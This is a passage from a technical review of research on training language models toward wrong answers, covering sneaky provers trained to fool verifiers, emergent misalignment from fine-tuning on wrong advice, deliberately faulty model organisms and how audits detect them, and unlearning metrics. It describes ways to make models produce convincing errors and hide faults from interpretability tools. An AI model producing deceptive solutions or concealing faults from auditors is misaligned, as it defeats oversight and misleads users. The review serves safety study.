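Penalising only replies freshly sampled from the model limits the damage, but a bad reply that occurs once in a million samples is almost never penalised. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second model to find low-scoring replies that the main model might still produce. Their method, RePULSe, applies gradient ascent to those replies while ordinary reinforcement learning raises the main model's average reward.

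In a small demonstration, DistilGPT2, an old and very small model, continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. Training with RePULSe made swear words much rarer than standard reinforcement learning did, with nearly the same average reward. But the trained model typically replied "member member" or "contributor contributor".

Zhao and colleagues added a strong KL penalty, with a coefficient of 10, to keep the model close to its original probabilities. With this penalty, replies became varied again and included "good man", "world leader" and "college professor".

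This is weak evidence about negative gradients. Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the toxicity classifier and the lack of any term to preserve fluency. Maximising that classifier's score could produce "member member" even without gradient ascent. The paper also includes no replies from the standard methods for comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also tested two larger chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, always with a KL penalty. RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of very bad replies, meaning those that scored below a set threshold. The threshold was low enough to exclude most gibberish, so most gibberish would not raise this rate, although it would still lower the average reward.

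An earlier version of the method failed because it compared the bad replies with one another and rewarded those that scored above their average. The main model soon learned to write replies that were bad but not the worst.

### When the penalised answers are correct

None of these experiments penalised correct answers, but the arithmetic is the same whether or not the penalised answers are correct. Old samples are therefore also dangerous when penalising correct answers, and TOPR's weight is still useful.

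The good results on mathematics may not carry over to training a model away from correct answers. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, the model already solved 63% of MATH problems in one attempt, so probability taken from wrong solutions could move to correct ones. When correct solutions are penalised, nothing similar ensures that their probability will move to believable wrong ones.

The reversed version also would not penalise gibberish unless the developer added a separate reward for fluency. Qwen3-8B-Base ended up writing garbled text even though the checker penalised it.

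Deng and colleagues' finding also suggests that penalising a right solution would probably make convincing wrong ones less likely too, because they share most of its steps. The model might then make cruder mistakes instead.

A KL penalty would help with fluency. Zhao and colleagues give the formula for the best possible model under such a penalty. Each reply's original probability is multiplied by e raised to the power of its reward divided by the penalty's coefficient, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With a coefficient of 0.2, and a reward of −1 for Paris and 0 for everything else, the running example ends up here:

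| | Paris | Lyon | London | the | of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Best model under the penalty | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The wrong answers keep their original proportions relative to one another, but the two function words together rise from 2% to 19%. If a model is usually right, nonsense can be very rare overall and still make up a sizeable share of its wrong answers.

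### Are prohibitions better than preferences?

"Via Negativa" (2026) argues that negative constraints are structurally superior to positive preferences for training a model, because people's preferences depend on context and nobody can list them completely, whereas each prohibition is a separate rule that can be checked by itself. On this view, developers should mainly teach models what to avoid. Zhu and colleagues' success with penalties alone seems to support this.

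Their experiment cannot settle the question, because one checker labelled every solution right or wrong based only on whether it matched a known correct answer. The experiment therefore compared two ways of using one signal, whereas the argument is about two different kinds of human judgement.

The other results support a weaker claim, that negative examples should get much of the weight. Zhu and colleagues found that training on correct solutions alone narrowed the range of answers, and Le Roux and colleagues found that it gave lower accuracy. But neither group got its best results without positive examples. Tang and colleagues tried different weightings of the examples on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best results when positive examples had half the weight of negative ones.

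Prohibitions also work well only if the model's next choice is good, as it often was for Qwen2.5-Math. Training with penalties alone led Qwen3-8B-Base to produce garbled text, even though its checker rejected every kind of wrong answer, including nonsense. A fairer test of the argument would train the same model on equal numbers of human prohibitions and human preferences, and would include models whose next choice is often poor.

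## 2024 to 2026: training models to give coherent wrong answers

A developer can specify what a good wrong answer looks like instead of only penalising the right one. They can reward only convincing errors or train the model on written examples. Rewards can produce errors that nobody has written down, but they work only as well as the checker that scores the answers. Training on examples keeps the text fluent but can change the model's behaviour on unrelated questions.

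### Rewards for fooling a checker

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted models to write solutions that people can check easily. They found that rewarding only the final answer does not keep the working readable. When models were trained this way on school mathematics problems, their answers stayed correct, but the working grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible.

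Their alternative is a game between two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger one, the prover, writes solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Its goal is to get the verifier to accept a correct solution in the helpful role and a wrong one in the sneaky role. In each round, a fresh verifier learns to rank correct solutions above wrong ones, using the output of earlier provers. A fresh prover then trains against it by reinforcement learning, with a small KL penalty.

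The sneaky prover's reward depends on v, which is the verifier's score minus the average score of the sneaky solutions sampled for the same problem:

wrong solution with v above 0: reward = v

correct solution with v above 0: reward = −v

any solution with v at or below 0: reward = −1

Here is how the rule would treat five invented solutions to one problem:

| Sneaky solution | v | Reward |
|---|---|---|
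| Wrong, with a subtle flaw | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Correct and clear | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Correct but clumsy | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, with an obvious flaw | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Gibberish | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The verifier has learned what correct solutions look like, so it should give gibberish a low score. Only wrong solutions that are more convincing than average earn a positive reward. The clumsy correct solution gets a smaller penalty than gibberish because the reward rule partly prioritizes being convincing over being wrong.

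Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, in which being wrong mattered more than being convincing. Wrong solutions received the verifier's score and correct ones received −2, which was lower than almost any score, so even gibberish earned a higher reward than a correct solution. The sneaky prover's accuracy then fell quickly, but its solutions became convincing more slowly, and the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the two roles settled into different styles, which the verifier could tell apart without learning to spot errors.

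The protection against nonsense depends on the verifier. In early rounds, the verifier accepted sneaky solutions that often contained several obvious mistakes and non sequiturs. Later flaws were subtler. When GPT-4 graded short portions of each solution, the worst portion stayed very poor while the average improved, which suggests that later solutions were mostly sound but contained a single flaw. People judging the solutions under a time limit also did worse in later rounds, although this result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws.

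The verifier's size seems to matter too. The main experiment used a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's training compute. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When it was as large as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust. Poorly chosen settings could also explain these two failures.

The sneaky role may have harmed the helpful one, because both used the same weights. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round and never matched that of a model trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems and another, the translator, to rewrite the solutions for the verifier. In its sneaky role, the translator receives the true answer, so it can avoid that answer without solving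 the problem. Correct answers and wrong answers with below-average scores both get −2 in this role, so a clumsy correct solution no longer does better than gibberish.

In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the honest translator scored 56.9% on school mathematics, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%. A prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3%, though Kim and Lee note that it had no chance to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people could spot the sneaky translator's errors.

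### Changing one step of a solution

The same approach works on single steps. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), Juneja, Nathani and Wang have one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the generator, rewrite a correct step so that it contains an error. A second model, the process reward model, judges whether the step is right. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, set up a similar contest between a "sneaky generator" and a critic, both based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The generators' rewards differ in one place:

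| Method | Error accepted | Error caught | No real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial process reward model | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Self-play critic (SPC) | +1 | −1 | −1 |

With the first set of rewards, gibberish could be a safe choice. It is certain to be wrong, and it costs nothing if the other model catches it. Juneja and colleagues close this gap in the program that decides whether a step counts as wrong. To count, a step must meet these conditions, among others:

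- It has between half and twice as many tokens as the original.
- Its similarity in meaning to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical, is between 0.5 and 0.9.
- Its edit distance from the original is at most 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It shares enough of the original's names, numbers and operators.

Other checks compare the results of the two steps and look for illegal algebra or inconsistent units. A string like "of of of of" would fail the first set of conditions, so the generator would presumably get −1 for it, as it would for a step with no error.

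One example shows how the errors changed during training. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd numbers double, and if it is even, the even numbers halve. The problem is to find the probability of then rolling a 2. After 500 training steps, the generator wrote that the die had three odd numbers, when it has two. After 1,000, it misread the rules and doubled every number. After 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly (2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one) but took their plain average, 1/4. Even rolls are twice as likely as odd ones, so the right answer is 2/9. The two later versions share almost no wording with the original step, which is hard to reconcile with the limit on edit distance.

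Juneja and colleagues add a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. They prove that the ideal generator under a KL penalty gives every possible step a probability above zero. They present this as protection against collapse, but it is weak because the generator could still write the same error 99.99% of the time.

The errors helped train a better checker. Models that used it to choose their steps were on average 3.4 points more accurate than with the best earlier trained checker, according to the paper, although a plain average of the printed scores gives about 2.3. The checker still missed cases where a solution applied a theorem whose conditions were not met, perhaps because the generator rarely made such errors.

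Chen and colleagues combine rewards with written examples. Their generator is first trained by ordinary fine-tuning on human-labelled pairs of correct and incorrect steps. For each pair, GPT-4 adds a short explanation of how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one, using one of five common types of error. Reinforcement learning starts only after this, when the generator can already write plausible errors.

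A separate model tests each error by its effect, rather than by comparing texts. It finishes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The error counts only if the model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This excludes harmless changes and real errors that the model corrects. Gibberish could still pass, because it could also make the solution fail, so the critic has to filter it out.

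Over two rounds, the share of altered steps that derailed a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 21.5% to 33.6%. Another run left out the examples of failed errors and trained the generator only on whether its valid errors fooled the critic. The share then fell to 12.1%, lower than before reinforcement learning, so rewarding deception alone had made the generator worse at producing real errors.

The critic's accuracy on one benchmark rose from 70.8% to 77.7%, but only when it trained against well-matched generators. When the improved critic was paired with a generator that fooled it just 13.2% of the time, training on the results lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%.

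### Fine-tuning on wrong advice

A developer who has a set of wrong answers can train a model on them with the likelihood loss, as researchers did in 2020 with distractors (wrong options) from real exams. The training text is fluent, so the output usually is too. The main risk is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving malicious or unethical replies to unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in models trained to write insecure code.

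*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with incorrect answers in eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each domain, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 unrelated prompts. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment, and none of the correct sets did. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

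Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The scoring may explain this, because it treated absurd or satirical replies as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more such replies.

The same group also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. Misalignment and incoherence both increased during training. The reported results come from the last checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent replies, or 15% under a looser definition, so they understate how far the text can deteriorate. A version of o3-mini without safety training became much more misaligned than the standard one.

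The reinforcement learning result helps narrow down the cause of misalignment. Written wrong answers come from a model instructed to be wrong, so they could contain traces of bad intent for the trained model to copy. A reward is a single number with far less information, but training on it also produced misalignment.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including some who give bad advice. Fine-tuning on wrong answers would strengthen those characters, so the model would also show their other traits. They tested this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activations into features. One feature, most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, distinguished all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in their comparison. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening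 it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model's answers to the 44 prompts still showed no misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code.

Misalignment was easy to reverse in this case. In a model trained on insecure code, about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar number of examples of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Someone building a model with a known fault could therefore use good examples from another domain, which may remove the wider misalignment while preserving more of the intended fault.

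### "Knowingly Wrong"

Bad medical or financial advice is harmful as well as false, so either property could cause the misalignment. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used answers that were false but harmless, and varied how wrong they were. The questions covered school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. A model wrote a wrong answer to each question and then rewrote it three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated all the versions, and the researchers sorted them into five levels. The examples below come from a smaller model that they also tested:

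| Level | Word problem (correct answer: 108) | Where to see the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110, after nearly correct working | Madrid |
| 3 | 324, after misreading a quantity | London |
| 5 | 240, after several false steps | "floating in the Gulf of Mexico" |

They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, on each level and asked it unrelated questions. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4% of its replies were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most extreme. General capability changed little, though some trivia sets slightly reduced the model's knowledge and some cooking sets slightly reduced its ability to follow instructions. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had given the training answers a lower probability relative to the correct ones.

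This seems to conflict with the OpenAI result that subtle errors do slightly more harm than obvious ones, but the two scales differ. The mildest level here includes essentially correct answers, while OpenAI's subtle errors were still wrong advice, often on matters where mistakes hurt people. OpenAI's scoring also excluded absurd replies.

After fine-tuning, the model's answers to new questions in the same subject were about as wrong as its training data. But when the true answer and one answer from each level were presented as multiple-choice options, the model still gave the true one the highest probability. A third measure used a truthfulness probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. The probe was less able to separate the truth from errors of the trained level. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement between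 the measures internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. But the training data contained no multiple-choice questions, so the model may have learned to be wrong in only one format.

### Twelve false facts

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then tried something closer to an ordinary update, in which a developer changes a single fact. They chose 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, and made two false data sets for each:

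- Instructed: the model writing the answers had orders to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain had won by 52% to 48%, and never to admit that this was false.
- Immersive: the model writing the answers received a coherent account of a world in which Remain had won, and a statement that it knew this to be true.

The researchers removed these instructions before training, so the training data contained only questions and answers. All the trained models asserted the false fact. For 11 of the 12 facts, the immersive version caused less misalignment on both sets of test questions. For the other fact, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on one set. The gap varied widely and was close to zero for three facts.

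The probe offers a possible explanation. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues computed a margin for each model:

surviving belief = (average probe score of true statements − average score of false ones) ÷ standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts

A positive margin means that the model's activations still favour the truth. Among the models trained on instructed data, those with larger margins tended to be more misaligned (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on the other). Pluto was an exception, with more misalignment than its margin predicted. The immersive data usually pushed the margin below zero.

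Twelve facts are a small sample. The margin also cannot be the whole explanation, because immersive data still caused less misalignment than instructed data at the same margin. The two versions also differed in wording, and a program that only counted words could identify the version 89.3% of the time. On a fact it had not seen, this fell to 59.6%, close to chance.

Checking the training data for harmful content would not have revealed the risk. Two automated filters flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact data set, compared with at least 75% of the bad medical and financial advice. The two versions also looked broadly similar when the original model's activations were scanned for eight character traits. One trait, sycophancy, was stronger in the instructed version for all seven facts examined, but this may reflect the obedient tone of the instructions.

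Capability declined more here than in the first experiment. On the two facts Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested, knowledge scores stayed within about one point of the original, but instruction-following scores were five to eight points lower than after training on the true version.

These results suggest that mild errors and a consistent setting are better choices for training a model to give wrong answers. "Madrid" is a safer training answer than "the Gulf of Mexico" and a better distractor. The evidence covers only Qwen and Gemma models trained with small sets of added weights. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test DPO or full fine-tuning.

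### The same errors in a different format

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object to explanations of emergent misalignment that ignore the form of the training data. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and did the same with examples of a model expressing unpopular tastes, such as a love of "out-of-tune recorder solos". They also rewrote insecure code as advice. Across the models and data sets, the code versions caused on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions.

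Training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for bad recorder music, caused misalignment too. Tastes are neither true nor false, so this result is also a problem for any explanation based only on false answers.

Li and colleagues argue that misalignment spreads mainly to prompts that resemble the training data. They recorded the original model's activations for 822 test prompts and measured how far each was from the average activation for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, replies to the more distant prompts were less malicious, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. They calculated this figure from averages over groups of prompts, using the best-performing layer of each model. Both choices make the relationship look stronger, though the pattern appeared in many layers.

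Misaligned models may not all change in the same way. In an OLMo model, bad medical and bad financial advice changed activations in similar directions (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical), but the changes caused by bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned replies from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found with insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

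Models that were only prompted to be evil did not show the pattern with distance, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general "evil persona". That goes further than their results allow, because a fine-tuned model could activate a malicious character mainly on prompts that resemble its training data, and two models can share a feature even if most of the other changes in them differ. Their work does show that a figure like 60% applies only to one combination of model, data and test questions. Training on wrong answers in another format, or testing with more distant questions, could give a much lower figure.

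### Checking a deliberately faulty model

Researchers who study model organisms want the fault without the side effects. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace argue that most projects test only whether the fault is present. Of the 11 earlier projects they list, none fully reported on general chat ability. They propose comparing each model organism with the original model in five ways:

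| What to check | Measure | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | How often the fault appears with its trigger and without it | Often with it, rarely without |
| Knowledge | Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test | Same as the original |
| Chat quality | A judge model's score for its replies | Same as the original |
| Natural reasoning | How often a judge can tell its working from the original's | 50%, or chance |
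| Natural activations | Share of words decoded from the change in activations that reveal the fault | 0% |

They applied these tests to 80 published models based on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Fine-tuning had taught these models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. The models followed the rule, but their chat quality was 85.7% of the original's and their naturalness score for reasoning only 46.7%. When asked to explain a decision, one model wrote nothing.

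Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with DPO, and their knowledge, chat quality and natural reasoning all improved significantly. So ordinary fine-tuning on a narrow task did more damage here than DPO, even though only DPO includes an explicit penalty.

Their other remedy is to move the trained weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

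Suppose training has changed the logits in the running example to 1.50 for Paris and 5.00 for Lyon, giving Lyon a probability of 0.94. If the logits changed linearly with the weights, a q of 0.5 would put Paris at 3.00 and Lyon at 3.31. Lyon would still be the greedy choice, but its probability would be only 0.52, and a sampler would return Paris 38% of the time. A developer therefore has to find a q that keeps enough of the fault while undoing enough of the damage.

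Wang and colleagues also built models with biases that could arise in practice when answering medical questions, such as favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Here too, DPO changed the original model less than ordinary fine-tuning did, and merging preserved more of its abilities.

### How the training method affects an audit

The training method also affects whether an auditor can find the fault. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with seven methods. Each model had one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually to within six percentage points.

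They then tried to detect the quirks with four tools that examine a model's activations. These included the logit lens, which converts activations into scores for possible next words, and an activation oracle, a second model trained to describe activations in plain language. The tools' success varied greatly between training methods, even though the quirks were about equally strong. No ranking of the methods held for every quirk, tool and type of model.

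Two training methods often made the quirk harder to find. One included the quirk in the original data for a late stage of training, where such a fault might arise naturally, instead of adding it afterwards. The other trained a fresh model on replies from a model that already had the quirk, and the resulting models were usually much harder to interpret. An interpretability tool that finds false baking facts in a conventionally fine-tuned model might therefore miss the same facts in a model that learned them another way.

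Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of these models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that kept more of the original model's abilities, so damage does not necessarily make a model's fault easier to find. The lens's success correlated with knowledge (0.76) and chat quality (0.61). The sample is small, and the training methods differed in other ways. But if the pattern holds, a badly damaged model organism could make a useful tool look ineffective, while a conventionally fine-tuned one could make the same tool look more effective than it would be on a natural fault.

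## 2023 to 2026: measuring broken output and answers that survive suppression

A low score for a suppressed answer can mean that the model has lost the fact, refuses to answer, words the answer differently or writes broken text. Distinguishing these cases requires other measurements.

### How an ignorant model answers

In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked 8-billion-parameter Llama models what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does for a living. Hsiao is one of TOFU's invented authors. The table shows the most likely replies from models never trained on her data and from models trained to forget it.

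| Training | Most likely replies |
|---|---|
| Without her data | A videographer, or a dermatologist in Taipei |
| Gradient ascent | "narratives", repeated |
| Gradient difference | "and" or "narratives", repeated |
| Inverted hinge | "the", repeated |
| NPO | Rambling text about hairdressers or electricians |
| DPO | A refusal, or "a civil engineer" |

The ignorant models made similar guesses. Three of them, trained from different random seeds, gave the sentence about a respected dermatologist in Taipei probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. None of the models trained to forget gave it more than about one in a billion. The DPO model's most likely reply was a refusal, but its second and third most likely replies both named civil engineering, presumably the fact it was supposed to forget, so a test that checked only the top reply would have missed them.

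Cho and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called FADE. They sample 100 replies per question from each model and add two averages:

FADE = average of ln(p_retrained ÷ p_unlearned) over the retrained model's replies + average of ln(p_unlearned ÷ p_retrained) over the unlearned model's replies

Identical models score zero. The next table applies the formula to the running example, with an invented ignorant model that still gives Paris 0.40.

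| | Paris | Lyon | London | the | of | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Before unlearning | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.30 |
| Paris removed, old proportions kept | 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.297 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 1.64 |
| Mostly "of" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 5.75 |

Suppressing "Paris" almost completely leaves the model less like one that never learned the answer than it was at the start, even though its replies are mostly sensible. Cho and colleagues found the same thing in practice. Their target was the distance between two retrained models with different seeds, and none of the five methods came close to it. The distance from a retrained model grew throughout training under gradient ascent and gradient difference, and often levelled off well above the target under DPO and NPO.

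FADE needs a retrained model, so it works on benchmarks but not for a real deletion request. It also counts a refusal as an error, because a model that never saw the data would usually guess instead.

### The same model, scored with two wordings

TOFU computes forget quality from truth ratios, which use a paraphrase of each correct answer instead of the wording in the training data. Cho and colleagues report forget quality as a base-10 logarithm, so zero is the best score and more negative scores are worse.

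They used gradient ascent to make a model forget 1% of the authors, and its score on paraphrased answers improved from −20.73 to −5.03. But the model still repeated the training answers word for word, including one saying that an author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. When they scored it on the original answers instead, the result was −31.05. The model gave the paraphrases about as little probability as a retrained model would, but the memorised sentences stayed highly probable. By contrast, Li and colleagues had found that a fact survived NPO in a new wording.

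The score of −5.03 was already a failure, since it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001. Reading the improvement as partial forgetting would be a mistake. The exact size of the drop is also doubtful, and the recited answers are better evidence than either score. With one value for each of the task's 40 questions, the statistical test behind forget quality can't give a score below about −22.7, so the −31.05 must come from more values or a different scale than the paper describes.

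### How much of the output is gibberish

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, measured broken text directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to forget 10% of the TOFU authors, then counted how many of its replies to the 400 questions about those authors were gibberish. The table's other columns give word overlap with the training answers.

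| Training | Gibberish | Overlap, forgotten questions | Overlap, retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained without the authors | 0% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | 45.25% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| NPO | 23.58% | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| SCRN | 10.75% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| DareU | 4.08% | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 0.03 | 0.80 |

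SCRUB alternates between updates on text to be forgotten and text to be retained, SCRN uses the curvature of the loss, and Lu and colleagues propose DareU. Almost a quarter of NPO's replies here were gibberish, despite its weaker push away from the text to be forgotten.

These rates describe particular runs more than they describe the methods. Gradient difference produced no gibberish here, but in Cho and colleagues' experiment all 100 of its replies to the question about the father were gibberish. The spread between runs is also unclear. Lu and colleagues report a spread of zero for every method, but that can't be right for NPO. Its figure of 23.58% of 400 replies is not a whole number, so it must be an average over runs with different results.

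A model can produce little gibberish on the forgotten questions and still be damaged elsewhere. SCRN produced gibberish on only about one forgotten question in nine, but its overlap on questions it should still answer was the second lowest in the table.

The count also groups very different faults. The gradient ascent sample repeats tokens, and the SCRUB sample is a string of stray letters and punctuation. The NPO sample begins with a normal sentence about civil engineering and then repeats "It instilled a sense of discipline". The DareU sample is a readable list of invented geology books with repetitive titles, and a reader might believe it.

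DareU avoids most of the gibberish by changing the training objective. Lu and colleagues first train a small classifier to estimate which person's data a reply came from. They then use reinforcement learning to lower its score for the person who asked for deletion, with a KL term on the retained data. The table gives their example, a question about which of an invented author's books reflects his father's work as a radiologist.

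| Reply | Attribution to the forgotten data | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The original model's correct answer | 0.9998 | −0.0074 |
| The retrained model's invented title | 0.0061 | −0.9984 |
| "keen keen keen" | 0.2824 | −1.5005 |

Minimising log-likelihood favours "keen keen keen", while minimising attribution favours the invented title. This is only one example, and the classifier's training doesn't guarantee that nonsense will always get a middling score. Lu and colleagues suggest that the KL term may be responsible for the low gibberish rate.

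### Full marks for nonsense

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term to existing unlearning losses that pushes the model's internal representations of forgotten text away from those of retained text. They measure forgetting by progress from the original model towards a retrained one. For each measure, such as word overlap, progress is:

|score after unlearning − original score| ÷ |retrained score − original score|

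Any value above 1 counts as 1. The forgetting score is the harmonic mean of these values, an average that low values pull down strongly.

If overlap is 0.91 before unlearning and 0.38 after retraining, as in Lu and colleagues' experiment, a sensible wrong answer with an overlap of 0.38 has a progress of 1. Gibberish with no overlap would score 1.72, but the cap reduces this to 1, the same as the sensible wrong answer. A rephrased correct answer with an overlap of 0.50 still scores 0.77.

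Tang and Khanna saw this problem and also checked the text. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer all 400 forgotten questions at several weights of the new term. They measured coherence as a gibberish classifier's probability that the text is clean, and repetition as the share of the most frequent four-token run.

| Weight of the new term | Coherence | Repetition | Overall unlearning score | Refusals |
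|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.868 | 0.056 | 0.688 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0.766 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.228 | 0.781 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0.785 | 0% |
| 2.0 | 0.481 | 0.618 | 0.780 | 0% |

The overall score, which combines forgetting with performance on retained questions, is highest at a weight of 1.0. The paper's main results use this setting, even though a single four-token phrase makes up nearly half of the text it produces. A developer who looked only at the score would choose this model over the one at 0.3, which scores 0.019 lower but writes far better text. The classifier rated the text at 0.3 slightly cleaner than the text with no added term, but it was also a little more repetitive and used a narrower range of tokens.

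The model did not refuse at any setting, so when it failed to give a coherent answer, it produced broken text. The damage seems to have been limited to the forgotten subject, since the added term lowered no result by more than 3.7 points on 13 measures of general ability and behaviour.

Tang and Khanna argue that degenerate text doesn't explain the gains at a weight of 1.0, because the added term also made forgotten answers harder to restore by further training. But the answers were hardest to restore at a weight of 0.3, which is a reason to prefer the lower weight.

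### Honest refusals and fake ones

If broken text and invented facts are both unacceptable, a developer may want the model to admit that it doesn't know. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) call unlearning honest if the model stays useful on retained subjects and keeps stating what it knows about them. On forgotten subjects, it has to have lost the knowledge, admit this, and stick to that position when asked again. A model fails if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or refuses once but abandons that refusal when asked again.

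They tested nine methods on questions about hazardous biology from WMDP. The tests of refusal work as follows:

1. Ask about 1,200 open questions and count refusals, both with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure.
2. After each refusal, ask "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" and count how often the model holds its position.
3. Add "I don't know" as option E to multiple-choice questions and count how often the model picks it.
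4. Replace the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", and count again.

In the fourth test, models trained with NPO and similar losses based on gradient ascent chose "I don't know" far more often than most other models did when it was option E, but they chose the irrelevant sentence about California about as often. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time. The SimNPO model chose them 20.77% and 19.87% of the time. Random choice among five options would give 20% for each.

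These models tended to choose the last option. Gu and colleagues trace this to the first token of the reply, where gradient ascent had left nearly all the probability on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones, as one would expect if the squeezing effect had run for many steps. The models also answered far fewer general-knowledge questions correctly. "Lie" is a strong word for a position bias in a damaged model, but the control is valuable because without it the most damaged models would have looked the most honest.

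One model trained to write "I don't know" refused often but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same facts, so the training had hidden the facts without removing them. Gu and colleagues then tried refusal training after RMU, a method that pushes the model's activations on text it is meant to forget towards a random direction. On its own, RMU removes the answers but rarely leads to refusals.

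Their own method, ReVa, keeps RMU's procedure and changes the direction. They take 20 prompts that an RMU model refused, extract the direction in its activations that goes with refusal, and train with this loss:

average over tokens of (distance between the activation and c × refusal direction)²

Here c sets how far the activations move. BLUR, in the next table, is a refinement of RMU.

| Training | Refused the first time | Refused both times | Chose "I don't know" |
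|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU with ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |
| BLUR with ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 9.2% |

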